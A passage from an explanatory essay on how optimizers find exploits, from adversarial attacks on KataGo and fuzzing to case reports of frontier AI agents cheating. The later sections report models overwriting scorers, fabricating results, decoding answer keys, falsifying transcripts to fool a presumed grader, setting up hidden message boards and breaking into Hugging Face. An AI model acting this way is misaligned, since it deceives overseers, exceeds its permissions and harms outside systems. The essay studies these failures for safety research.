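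An untrained network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so it has little to learn from. The team therefore first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version each time it won more than half its games. Later they also gradually increased KataGo's look-ahead.

Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without look-ahead, which makes KataGo roughly as strong as one of Europe's hundred best players. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary left a few stones in areas KataGo controlled, and KataGo passed as if it had already won. But under the rules KataGo had trained on, areas containing enemy stones don't count, so the adversary also passed and won on points.

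The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But the rule also blocked passing in some positions where it is the only safe move, and another adversary soon learned to set up such positions.

Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a much stronger adversary, which took 14% as much computing power to train as KataGo. It places a small group of stones that looks dead, gets KataGo to build a closed ring around it, and slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In one typical game, the adversary began to surround the ring at move 74, and KataGo could have saved it with a simple move at any time until move 189. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

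This adversary won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, which is well beyond human strength. A fair share is 50%, so the best opponent could beat that by at least 47 percentage points against KataGo. The adversary still won 72% of games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home computers.

The adversary plays badly. It ranked as a novice after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, and a team member who was new to Go beat it. Yet a Go expert on the team learned the ring strategy from the adversary's game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

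This is a serious problem for the argument from selection. The exploit scored extremely well under KataGo's ordinary goal of winning, yet KataGo, by most standards a very capable optimizer, didn't find it. However, this case doesn't show how often self-play misses weaknesses. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find the easy exploits and then trains the program to resist them. The remaining weaknesses are the ones it missed, and nobody knows how many it found and removed.

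### Attempts to defend Go programs

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the newer networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

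*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense and two others. One spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board locally, with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defended program | New adversary | Visits per move by the defender | Adversary's wins |
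|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

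The gift attack exploits a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. The other adversaries varied the ring's size or the stones inside it. People find all these variants about equally easy to handle, but a network that had learned to defend against one often failed against the next.

The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games once the defender used 4,096 visits, and more training didn't help. According to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, the 65% in the second row fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. Defending against a known attack also took fairly little computing power. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defender.

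The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their figures don't measure how hard today's KataGo is to beat. Its developers have continued to add training positions from known blind spots. In Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator David Wu says that it now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for training examples to cover.

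KataGo has also released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a Go analysis service, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That is encouraging for ordinary play, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also strong in ordinary play and lost most of its games to the ring attack.

### Why self-play missed the ring

One explanation is that KataGo only ever played opponents like itself. Neither side in its training games had a reason to build rings, so rings were very rare and the network learned little about them. The transformer's failure supports this explanation because it makes the network's design a less likely cause. Better evidence is that KataGo learned to handle the original attack through ordinary self-play, with winning still its goal, once a few training games began near a ring. The rarity of rings in training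 therefore seems to matter. Similarly, in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, control runs without worthless strings in the fine-tuning data never exploited the judge.

A famous Go problem, *Igo Hatsuyoron* 120, offers similar evidence. It comes from a Japanese collection of the early 1700s and contains shapes that rarely occur in normal games. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, reports that earlier programs almost completely failed to analyze it correctly. Wu then trained a version of KataGo on self-play games that all started from this position. About halfway through a week of training, it began to produce good moves that Wu had not seen in any human analysis, so self-play could find such moves when it started from the relevant position.

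Training only against strong opponents can leave other weaknesses. One small network on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page appears to have been optimized to beat superhuman opponents. According to the page, the network may play poor moves when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations.

A related explanation is that KataGo's own estimates lead it away from the exploit, because the moves leading to it look bad. In the typical game above, KataGo put its own chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. A copy of KataGo on the other side would have rated the adversary's opening just as poorly and avoided it. Self-play eventually learns from who wins, but it would learn this exploit only if a player made weak-looking moves for most of the game and then captured the ring.

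More look-ahead doesn't reliably fix those estimates. Wang and colleagues took five positions from lost games in which KataGo still had a winning move, and gave it a billion visits to find one. It chose a losing move in all five.

Starting with weak opponents made the adversary's task easier because it could win some games at each stage and learn from them. It first learned to beat KataGo playing without look-ahead by capturing large groups, most of which were not rings. It began to rely on rings later, and learned to beat stronger settings only near the end of training.

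The adversary's goal was almost the same as KataGo's, since both were trying to win. The main difference was that the adversary's opponent stayed fixed, so it could gain from any mistake that opponent kept making. An early version of the adversary won 65% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits after using only 4.7% of KataGo's computing power. This counts as a targeted search, because trying to win a two-player game amounts to trying to make the opponent fail. But the adversary only needed to practice against the system that had the flaw, without an explicit goal of finding flaws.

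### Agents that study their opponents

KataGo's training didn't tailor its play to a particular opponent. This is common among the strongest game programs, most of which aim for an equilibrium, according to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025). The paper's own program, which plays a version of chess with hidden pieces, is also designed to aim for an equilibrium, so it may do less well against weak players than a program built to exploit them.

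Other programs do study their opponents. *SAGE* (2026) describes a language-model player that adapts to its opponent's habits. In Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, it won steadily against an opponent that always matched its bid to the prize, while an ordinary language model lost ground against the same opponent. It gained less against random or near-perfect players, which have fewer habits to exploit. *StratFormer* (2026) describes a poker agent that did better than equilibrium play against 8 of 12 opponents. Its gain averaged 0.106 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a standard forced bet) and reached 0.821 against the most exploitable opponent. It lost 0.050 big blinds per hand against an equilibrium player.

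Such an agent doesn't have to assume that its opponent plays as it does, so part of the first explanation doesn't apply to it. But it can only learn habits it sees. KataGo's blind spot appeared so rarely in normal games that someone could watch thousands of them without suspecting it. To discover the blind spot, an agent would need to experiment on KataGo or a copy, or work out from KataGo's training where it was likely to fail.

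An agent that shares its opponent's misjudgment will reject a plan built on weak-looking moves before the plan gets far. An agent can avoid this problem if it can predict the opponent's mistakes separately from its own view of the position. The adversary did this by consulting KataGo's network, and the Go expert did it after studying the game records.

The small change in the goal does not protect against such an agent. Anyone who wants to beat a particular rival and can practice on a copy of it is already in the adversary's position. People can also reason about their opponents, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses between KataGo's release in 2019 and their own work. Many players had used KataGo to practice or analyze games, but probably few were looking for ways it could lose.

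### Software testing

Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program huge numbers of randomly generated or randomly altered inputs and waiting for it to crash. It is a targeted search because its purpose is to make the program fail. Its record therefore helps answer the separate question of whether aiming at failure is enough to find weaknesses.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied two widely used fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. They recorded the time of each discovery, then calculated how the results would change if more machines produced inputs faster, with no loss from coordinating them. On one set of 25 programs with known flaws, 512 machines would find in under a minute the same flaws that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each additional flaw would require multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor.

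Böhme and Falk explain both results by treating a fuzzer as a blind sampler, which needs proportionally more inputs to find rarer flaws. Suppose one flaw turns up once in a thousand inputs, the next once in ten thousand, and the next once in a hundred thousand. Each new flaw takes about ten times as many inputs as the one before. Finding a flaw it has already found takes the fuzzer no more inputs the second time, so twice as many machines find it in half the time.

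Böhme and Falk imagine a company that has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines. It uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need about 250 million machines to find five more in a month. An attacker with 5 million would find about 0.75 on average. (The paper puts the chance of finding one at about 15% or less, which seems to leave out the factor of five.)

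The fuzzers in these experiments get some feedback, because they keep inputs that reach new parts of the program and build on them. This feedback rewards exploration but doesn't measure how close an input is to causing a crash. Progress can also be uneven. On Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, which reads XML files, coverage unexpectedly began to grow faster partway through a long run. A fuzzer that seems to have run out of discoveries may just not have reached the next part of the program yet.

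A search aimed at failure can still miss flaws for a long time if it mostly guesses. A search guided by an understanding of how the system works can have a much better chance of finding the same flaws. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are some evidence for this, since their models found them in cryptography that specialists had studied for years. But these weaknesses are mathematical, unlike the coding errors that fuzzers look for, and the companies have withheld their methods, so it isn't clear how hard the weaknesses were to find.

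### How long a miss remains good evidence

When a search finds nothing, that is mainly evidence about what the same kind of search would find. A million random inputs without a crash are good evidence that more random inputs will rarely crash the program, but someone who reads the code and writes an input by hand may have a far better chance of crashing it. KataGo's 57 million games were good evidence that self-play from ordinary starting positions would keep missing the ring for a while, but they were no evidence about whether an adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo would find it.

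Even for the same kind of search, the number of new flaws found depends on by what factor the total amount of searching grows. Suppose a company has run a fuzzer on the same machines for ten years. An eleventh year adds 10% to the total, and Böhme and Falk's rule predicts few new flaws. Increasing the total tenfold would find about 24 times as many new flaws as that extra year. A clean record can therefore remain good evidence for years while the total grows slowly, then become much weaker evidence when computing power becomes much cheaper.

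A new kind of searcher can immediately make the record obsolete, unless something like a cryptographic backdoor protects the flaw from every efficient search. Once someone has found an exploit, others may not need to search for it. By the time Wang and colleagues published in 2023, other people had used the ring strategy to beat KataGo and four other strong Go programs.

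## Case reports from frontier AI systems

Unlike KataGo, which could only play moves on a board, today's strongest language models also work as agents that read files, run commands and search the web. They can often reach the program that scores their work. Since 2025, evaluators and developers have reported many cases of such agents cheating on their tasks. These models are far more capable than those in the controlled training runs, and most of the flaws they exploited were accidental, but outsiders know little about how the models' training produced this behavior.

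### Cheating at software tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research tasks and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. A scorer timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer. o3's program looked up the answer that the scorer had already computed and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a step that the scorer needed for accurate timing. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

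The rate depended heavily on the task. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated every time. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, which made cheating easier and may have prompted it to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

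METR paid human testers for high scores on its tasks, but it knows of only one who cheated the way o3 did. People had simpler options, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them. Anyone who had used human behavior to estimate the risk would have concluded that these exploits were very rare.

The exploits raised o3's scores, but o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. METR thinks the model learned to cheat in training, where high scores did earn reward, and continued to do so in the tests. Its behavior on a set of programming-contest problems fits this explanation. In many runs, o3 wrote code to read stored answers, although there were none and it had no evidence that there were any.

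In each task, o3 seems to have reasoned its way to the exploit. METR built a classifier to detect plans to cheat in o3's chain of thought (the text a model writes to itself before it answers), and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 past queries. The flagged passages that METR read contained such plans. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans was what the user wanted, it answered "no" all ten times. Chance may still have played a part earlier, if reinforcement learning happened to produce a general habit of examining the scorer and then strengthened it. The model could then have worked out new exploits for itself.

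A year later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In its system card, which reports its tests of the model, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", according to R&D World.

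METR gave no cheating rate for Sol, but cheating had a large effect on METR's main measurement, the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol's result was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when METR counted it as success. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, so Sol had evidently cheated in every attempt at those tasks.

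### Telling models not to cheat

METR also added different instructions to one of o3's optimization tasks and ran each version 20 times. It counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
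| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because scientists will use the result in Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs, so the instructions could have had a modest effect in either direction, but none of them came close to stopping the behavior.

Some later models respond better. Anthropic tests its models on tasks that have no honest solution, where the right response is to say so. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these cheating rates for that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6:

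| Model | Impossible task | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview | Coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Mythos Preview | Operating a computer through its screen | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction cut Mythos Preview's cheating rate by almost half on coding and by about 70% on computer use. With Opus 4.6, one rate fell and the other rose. An impossible task is a severe test because honest work gets no reward, so even an unreliable exploit has a better expected result. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern in training, where loopholes spread more easily on hard problems. Even so, both models cheated less than half the time, so a model won't necessarily exploit a loophole just because doing so would be rewarded.

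The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models cheat more, as they should if capability alone drove models into exploits. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally do, although each has an exception (GPT models in one, Claude models in the other), and a third in which they cheat less. The UK's AI Security Institute found no clear trend in its cybersecurity tests (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*) and thinks that training methods matter as well as raw capability. Rogero also reports that exploits have become more sophisticated. Greater capability therefore seems to make more exploits available to a model, while its training strongly influences whether it uses them.

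### Exploits found by chance, by lookup and by reasoning

Rogero describes three further cases in which models reached an exploit in very different ways.

In one case, a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned such creatures more often, without having to understand the scoring. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models, which strengthened the habit. This closely resembles the controlled experiments, in which training amplified any rewarded pattern that the model already produced.

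In the second case, the model had to do little more than look up the answer. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix real software bugs in a benchmark called SWE-bench Pro. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. This exploit was common and scored well. A programmer might also look up a known fix at work, and doing so counts as cheating here only because the benchmark is supposed to measure problem solving.

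The third case is the clearest example of an exploit that takes several steps of reasoning. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require web research. In some runs, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking, searched for the answer key online and tried to decode it. Two attempts succeeded and sixteen failed. Sampling short answers from the model before the test would have been unlikely to reveal this behavior, because the model had to infer that it was taking a test before it had any reason to look for the key. The task had nothing to do with security, and its ordinary goal was to find the right answer.

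It isn't always possible to tell whether a model planned an exploit. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of reward hacking cases included an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. But AISI found that models often wrote nothing about their cheating, and when asked about it afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. Some models vary how much reasoning they write for each action, so a missing rationale is weak evidence that a model stumbled on the exploit.

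In one of AISI's cases, a configuration error had made a cybersecurity task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In a similar but much larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

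OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. Agents were told that they would fail if they used any other method. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken this way. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks.

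OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents exchanged messages and at most 4% took part in the attack. About 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a prototype not intended for release. Most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

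#### A check that did not exist

OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored. This was the primary motive for about 60% of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, while about 30% wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough because an AI model assigned the motives and the two categories overlap.

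The agents were interested in the scorer because they already had a way to cheat. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking the programs. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject any string they had obtained improperly. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this grader. At least 96 of them falsified small parts of their own transcripts, apparently as tests.

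OpenAI had never set up such a grader, so an agent could have passed by submitting the string. A process that learned only from the actual scores, like the training runs in the controlled experiments, would have settled on that cheat and had no use for Hugging Face. These agents instead acted on a false belief about the scoring. An optimizer that plans can therefore enter an exploit regime that doesn't raise its score, as long as it expects a benefit.

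An expected benefit to their own scores doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. Many agents shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks, and some gave up their chance of passing to run experiments for the group. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may partly explain this behavior.

#### Common intentions and rare discoveries

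Looking for a way to cheat was not unusual for these models. They had been setting up unauthorized message boards during training since May. OpenAI erased one on July 6 and restarted its experiments the next day. By the evening of July 8, agents had created a new board. A few hours later another agent, unaware of that board, created the one that most agents went on to use.

Finding a way into Hugging Face was much rarer, and each of the main breakthroughs came from a single agent. But the others didn't need to repeat the search. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. If each agent independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a particular weakness, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 agents will find it. Once that agent tells the others, they can all use it.

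Many agents recognized in their discussions that the attack was outside their task, but only a few held back. One agent justified carrying on by writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the plan manipulative. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

#### Between targeted search and an ordinary goal

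OpenAI had assigned these agents security work and switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with cyberattacks. Their task was itself a targeted search, since each agent had to make a particular program fail. But the agents attacked Hugging Face and the scorer, which were not their assigned targets, for the ordinary goal of passing the test.

The incident is therefore good evidence that agents told to break one system may go on to break others. It is weaker evidence about, for example, an agent keeping a company's accounts, because that agent would not start with a security task or with its filters off. The o3 and BrowseComp cases are more relevant to such an agent, because those models looked for weaknesses in their tests without being told to break anything, though they did far less harm.

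### What the reports leave out

Most of these reports can't be used to estimate how often exploits occur. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR chose 18 of them from more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations because they seemed the most interesting. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and only three from an OpenAI post, a difference that may reflect how much each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents. The Decoder reported that METR has since urged companies to record incidents systematically.

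A better approach is to count the failures in a set of ordinary sessions. Rogero cites a study in which Transluce, a research group, searched real conversations between programmers and coding agents for exaggerated claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring. Nearly 2% of the conversations contained a severe case.

Even a careful count of cheating depends on how well investigators detect it. For the same runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR had people inspect unusually high scores and an AI monitor read the transcripts. Together, the two methods found five cases of cheating, but they overlapped on only two. Subtle cheating might escape both. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident it would have detected them.

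The exploits in these reports also tend to be ones a capable programmer could find, such as using a visible scoring function or a published fix. Investigators are most likely to notice a cheat that leaves a clear trace or produces an impossible score. So the reports are good evidence that models with ordinary goals use accessible flaws, but they contain little about weaknesses as well hidden as KataGo's blind spot for rings.

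All the exploits described here worked through software, scoring rules or published answers. o3's program for the graphics chip came closest to involving physics, because its score depended on how long a real chip took to run it. o3 interfered with the timing software, though an optimizer might instead have exploited some undocumented property of the chip, as Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit did. o3 could edit the code around its task, which was probably the easier way to a high score, whereas evolution could change only Thompson's circuits and not the software that scored them. An agent that designs hardware and can't access its scorer would be a better test of whether language models also exploit physical effects that designers didn't account for.

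## The argument over whether a capable planner seeks out exploits

The agents that cheated on their tasks exploited external scorers. Since 2022, AI safety researchers have also argued about errors in an agent's own judgment. An agent that plans must rate the outcomes it imagines, and its ratings will sometimes be wrong. If it searches hard enough for highly rated plans, it might exploit those errors.

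The case for this view has four steps:

1. Training gives an agent a standard that matches its designers' wishes only approximately.
2. An approximate standard stops being a good guide under strong optimization.
3. A capable planner optimizes strongly for whatever its standard rates highly.
4. So it will find plans that its standard rates far too highly.

Most of the dispute is about step 3.

### Proxies under strong optimization

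In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines people labelling an AI's actions as good or bad and training it to do more of the good ones. If the labels are mistaken, the AI learns to make things look good. Or the AI may learn a goal that fits the labels in training but not elsewhere, much as evolution selected humans for having offspring and humans then invented contraception. Wentworth thinks neither problem becomes really bad until someone optimizes hard.

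Wentworth also thinks that some proxies hold up. Suppose engineers want a device whose stray radio waves reveal nothing about its internal signals. If they only make sure that the two are uncorrelated, information can still leak. For example, if the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the radio signal is its square, the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper can tell whether the internal signal was 0. A better requirement is zero mutual information, which means that the radio signal reveals nothing about the internal one, however cleverly an eavesdropper analyzes it.

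*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to examine when maximizing a proxy does harm. In the model, people value several features of the world, each of which requires resources, and the proxy counts only some of them. Maximizing the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level, because as long as one is above its minimum, the optimizer can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a counted one.

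In one example, the features are happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true value is x + y, but the proxy counts only x. Suppose an optimizer starts at x = y = 3, where the true value is 6. It can first raise x to about 3.6 without reducing beauty, which brings the true value to 6.6. After that it has to trade beauty for happiness, and it ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a true value of 4.25. An optimizer that started at x = y = 2 would end at the same point, slightly above its starting value of 4.

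Neth shows that the outcome is worse than the starting point if some uncounted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. The result concerns the long run and doesn't establish how soon the decline begins.

Beauty disappears in this model because it uses up resources, not because anything looks for errors in the proxy. But the model assumes an optimizer that maximizes the proxy, so it supports step 2 but takes step 3 as given.

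### The planner as adversary

In February 2023, a forum user called DragonGod asked why an AI's safety should have to withstand adversarial pressure from within. DragonGod argued that if an AI is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a massive mistake. One participant replied that "the planning module of the agent will try to break alignment". The participant described an agent with a value function that scores each outcome and a planner that searches for actions leading to high scores. If the value function mistakenly gives some bad outcomes very high scores, the planner's ordinary search will tend to find them.

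The participants then discussed an agent whose designers want it to make diamonds. Its value function also accepts a fake, which the participants called a "liemond". Fakes take so few resources to make that the agent can get a far higher total from them than from diamonds. The agent considers three projects: simulating other superintelligent AIs, researching diamonds, and researching fakes. It rejects the simulation because those AIs might manipulate it, and it chooses research on fakes over research on diamonds.

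Another participant objected that the agent has no reason to think of making fakes. In training, it learned methods that produce real diamonds, and it would look for better ones by, for example, studying geology. It would accept a fake if handed one, but fakes come from a different process, and nothing in its experience would lead it to that process. The first participant answered that intelligent agents do think of options far from their experience. Someone who wants to save lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that their minds can one day run on a computer, even though everyone that person had saved before had a body.

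Whether an agent comes across fakes depends largely on how far they are from what it is already doing. In a related discussion, Rohin Shah described a close case, in which a diamond-making agent finds a way to save energy that leaves some impurities in the stones. It runs so many factories that even a 0.001% saving matters, so it has to decide how impure a diamond can be. An agent that keeps looking for cheaper methods could drift in small steps towards something its designers wouldn't call a diamond. It is less likely to come across a fake that needs a separate technology this way.

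### Wanting diamonds and wanting high grades

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, had already criticized step 3 in a series of posts in late 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker. Turner distinguishes an agent that wants diamonds from one that wants a high score from a grader, where the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. The second kind, which Turner calls a grader-optimizer, does search for the grader's errors, because a high score meets its goal even if the plan gets that score by fooling the grader. It can do this without tampering with anything, since the grader could be a fixed rule, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan after thinking about it.

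Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard. In one version, the boy comes to care about working hard. In the other, he cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. Both boys behave alike at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which biases her ratings without her noticing, and the second boy finds that he can score better by spending time near the teacher. As he gets smarter, he finds bigger errors in her ratings. The first boy has no reason to exploit them, because doing so wouldn't help him work hard.

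An agent can use ratings without being a grader-optimizer. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a rating to choose, but their aim is to have fun, not to find the plan with the highest conceivable rating.

Turner defines a value as anything in an agent's decision-making that pushes it towards certain choices in certain situations. Valuing candy might consist of a few thousand small habits, and someone who lost several of them would still like candy. These habits guide the agent's search, so they don't have to produce sensible evaluations of every conceivable plan.

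Turner also expects agents that can reason about their own thinking to avoid their blind spots. If such an agent considered generating every possible plan and carrying out the one it rated highest, it could predict that that plan would probably fool it and produce few diamonds. It would then have a reason, by its own standards, not to search that way. Turner accepts that an agent built to search all plans like this would run into extreme errors even if it rated the plans by diamonds.

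Turner therefore recommends abandoning designs that motivate an AI to get high grades, and is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an AI of similar intelligence. FAR.AI reached a compatible view in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, where it worries most about weaknesses in the models used to train or check an AI. It thinks an AI with good aims but exploitable weaknesses would not necessarily be dangerous.

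### Where the plans come from

Turner reports considering at most three plans in most planning sessions, rather than searching all possible plans. Shah replied that considering only a few plans doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because those plans are not random. If an agent gets impressive results from three plans, it must have done most of its selection before considering them.

A defender of Turner's position offered an analogy from image generation. Suppose a program samples 10,000 pictures from a model trained to produce natural-looking images, then keeps the five that a face-recognition network scores highest. The network has many blind spots, but the five pictures will almost certainly show faces. This follows from the bound for blind sampling. If the image model produces a picture that fools the network once in a trillion samples, the chance of getting even one in 10,000 samples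 is at most one in 100 million.

So a limited search over proposals from a good source can be safe even if the evaluator is weak. But the guarantee depends on the source, as it does for a quantilizer, and in many designs training changes the source, because the part that proposes actions learns from the part that evaluates them. Turner's defender argued that the proposer learns only from situations that occur in training. For instance, an agent that never made counterfeit money in training never got feedback that would draw it towards counterfeiting. The participant who defended the planner-as-adversary view replied with the example of an evaluator that overrates blue diamonds. The proposer learns to favor blue, and may start painting diamonds when it later comes across a bucket of blue paint.

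The same exchange produced a more specific mechanism. Suppose an agent finds an error in its evaluator about every 100 training steps, and its trainers take 50 steps to correct each one. The agent is then rewarded for trying odd tricks each time it finds an error, while the corrections change only the evaluator. The habit of trying such tricks could persist even after every trick the agent found had stopped working. Turner's defender expected this habit to weaken relative to habits that earn rewards more steadily. Either could happen, depending on how often the tricks earn rewards and whether the corrections also affect the habit.

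Turner published a rough program for an agent that wants diamonds. It starts with an empty plan, samples five changes at a time, and accepts a change if it raises the number of diamonds the agent expects. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Turner warned that the sketch leaves a lot out, but it shows how hard it is to keep evaluation out of planning. Each round samples only five changes, but hundreds of rounds that build on each other amount to a guided search, which can reach plans the agent would almost never sample in one step. The agent then relies on its ability to predict when such a search will mislead it.

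Human experience suggests that the ability to reflect on one's own thinking gives only limited protection against exploits. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, argued in the same debate that people have this ability but still often fall for scams, cults and crazy ideologies. Turner replied that most such cases involve someone trying to persuade others. Dai answered that many of these ideologies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. Turner then accepted that dangerous ideas may be more common than the original argument had assumed. Dai added that an AI that does as much thinking as a whole society might come across such ideas as often as a society does.

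Turner also conceded that one part of an agent can mislead another. For example, someone's desire for a golden laptop might lead them to see the purchase as a way to stimulate the economy, which appeals to their wish to help others. Turner expects sufficiently intelligent agents to resolve such conflicts.

### An exploit or a good idea

Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, objected that Turner's distinction takes the agent's point of view. A designer who wants diamonds may end up with an agent that wants diamonds *as the agent understands them*. If their ideas of a diamond differ, the agent may do something it considers a clever way to make lots of diamonds but the designer considers an exploit. The conflict is then between agent and designer rather than actor and grader. Turner later attributed the disagreement to unclear writing and added a narrower definition of grader optimization.

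This objection separates two kinds of error. In the first, the agent wrongly predicts what a plan will do. It expects diamonds and gets none, even by its own idea of a diamond. Turner's argument works well here, because the agent has good reason to avoid errors that defeat its own goal. In the second, the agent predicts the outcome correctly, but its idea of a diamond is too broad. Avoiding self-deception doesn't prevent this second error, since an agent that counts fakes as diamonds isn't deceiving itself when it makes them.

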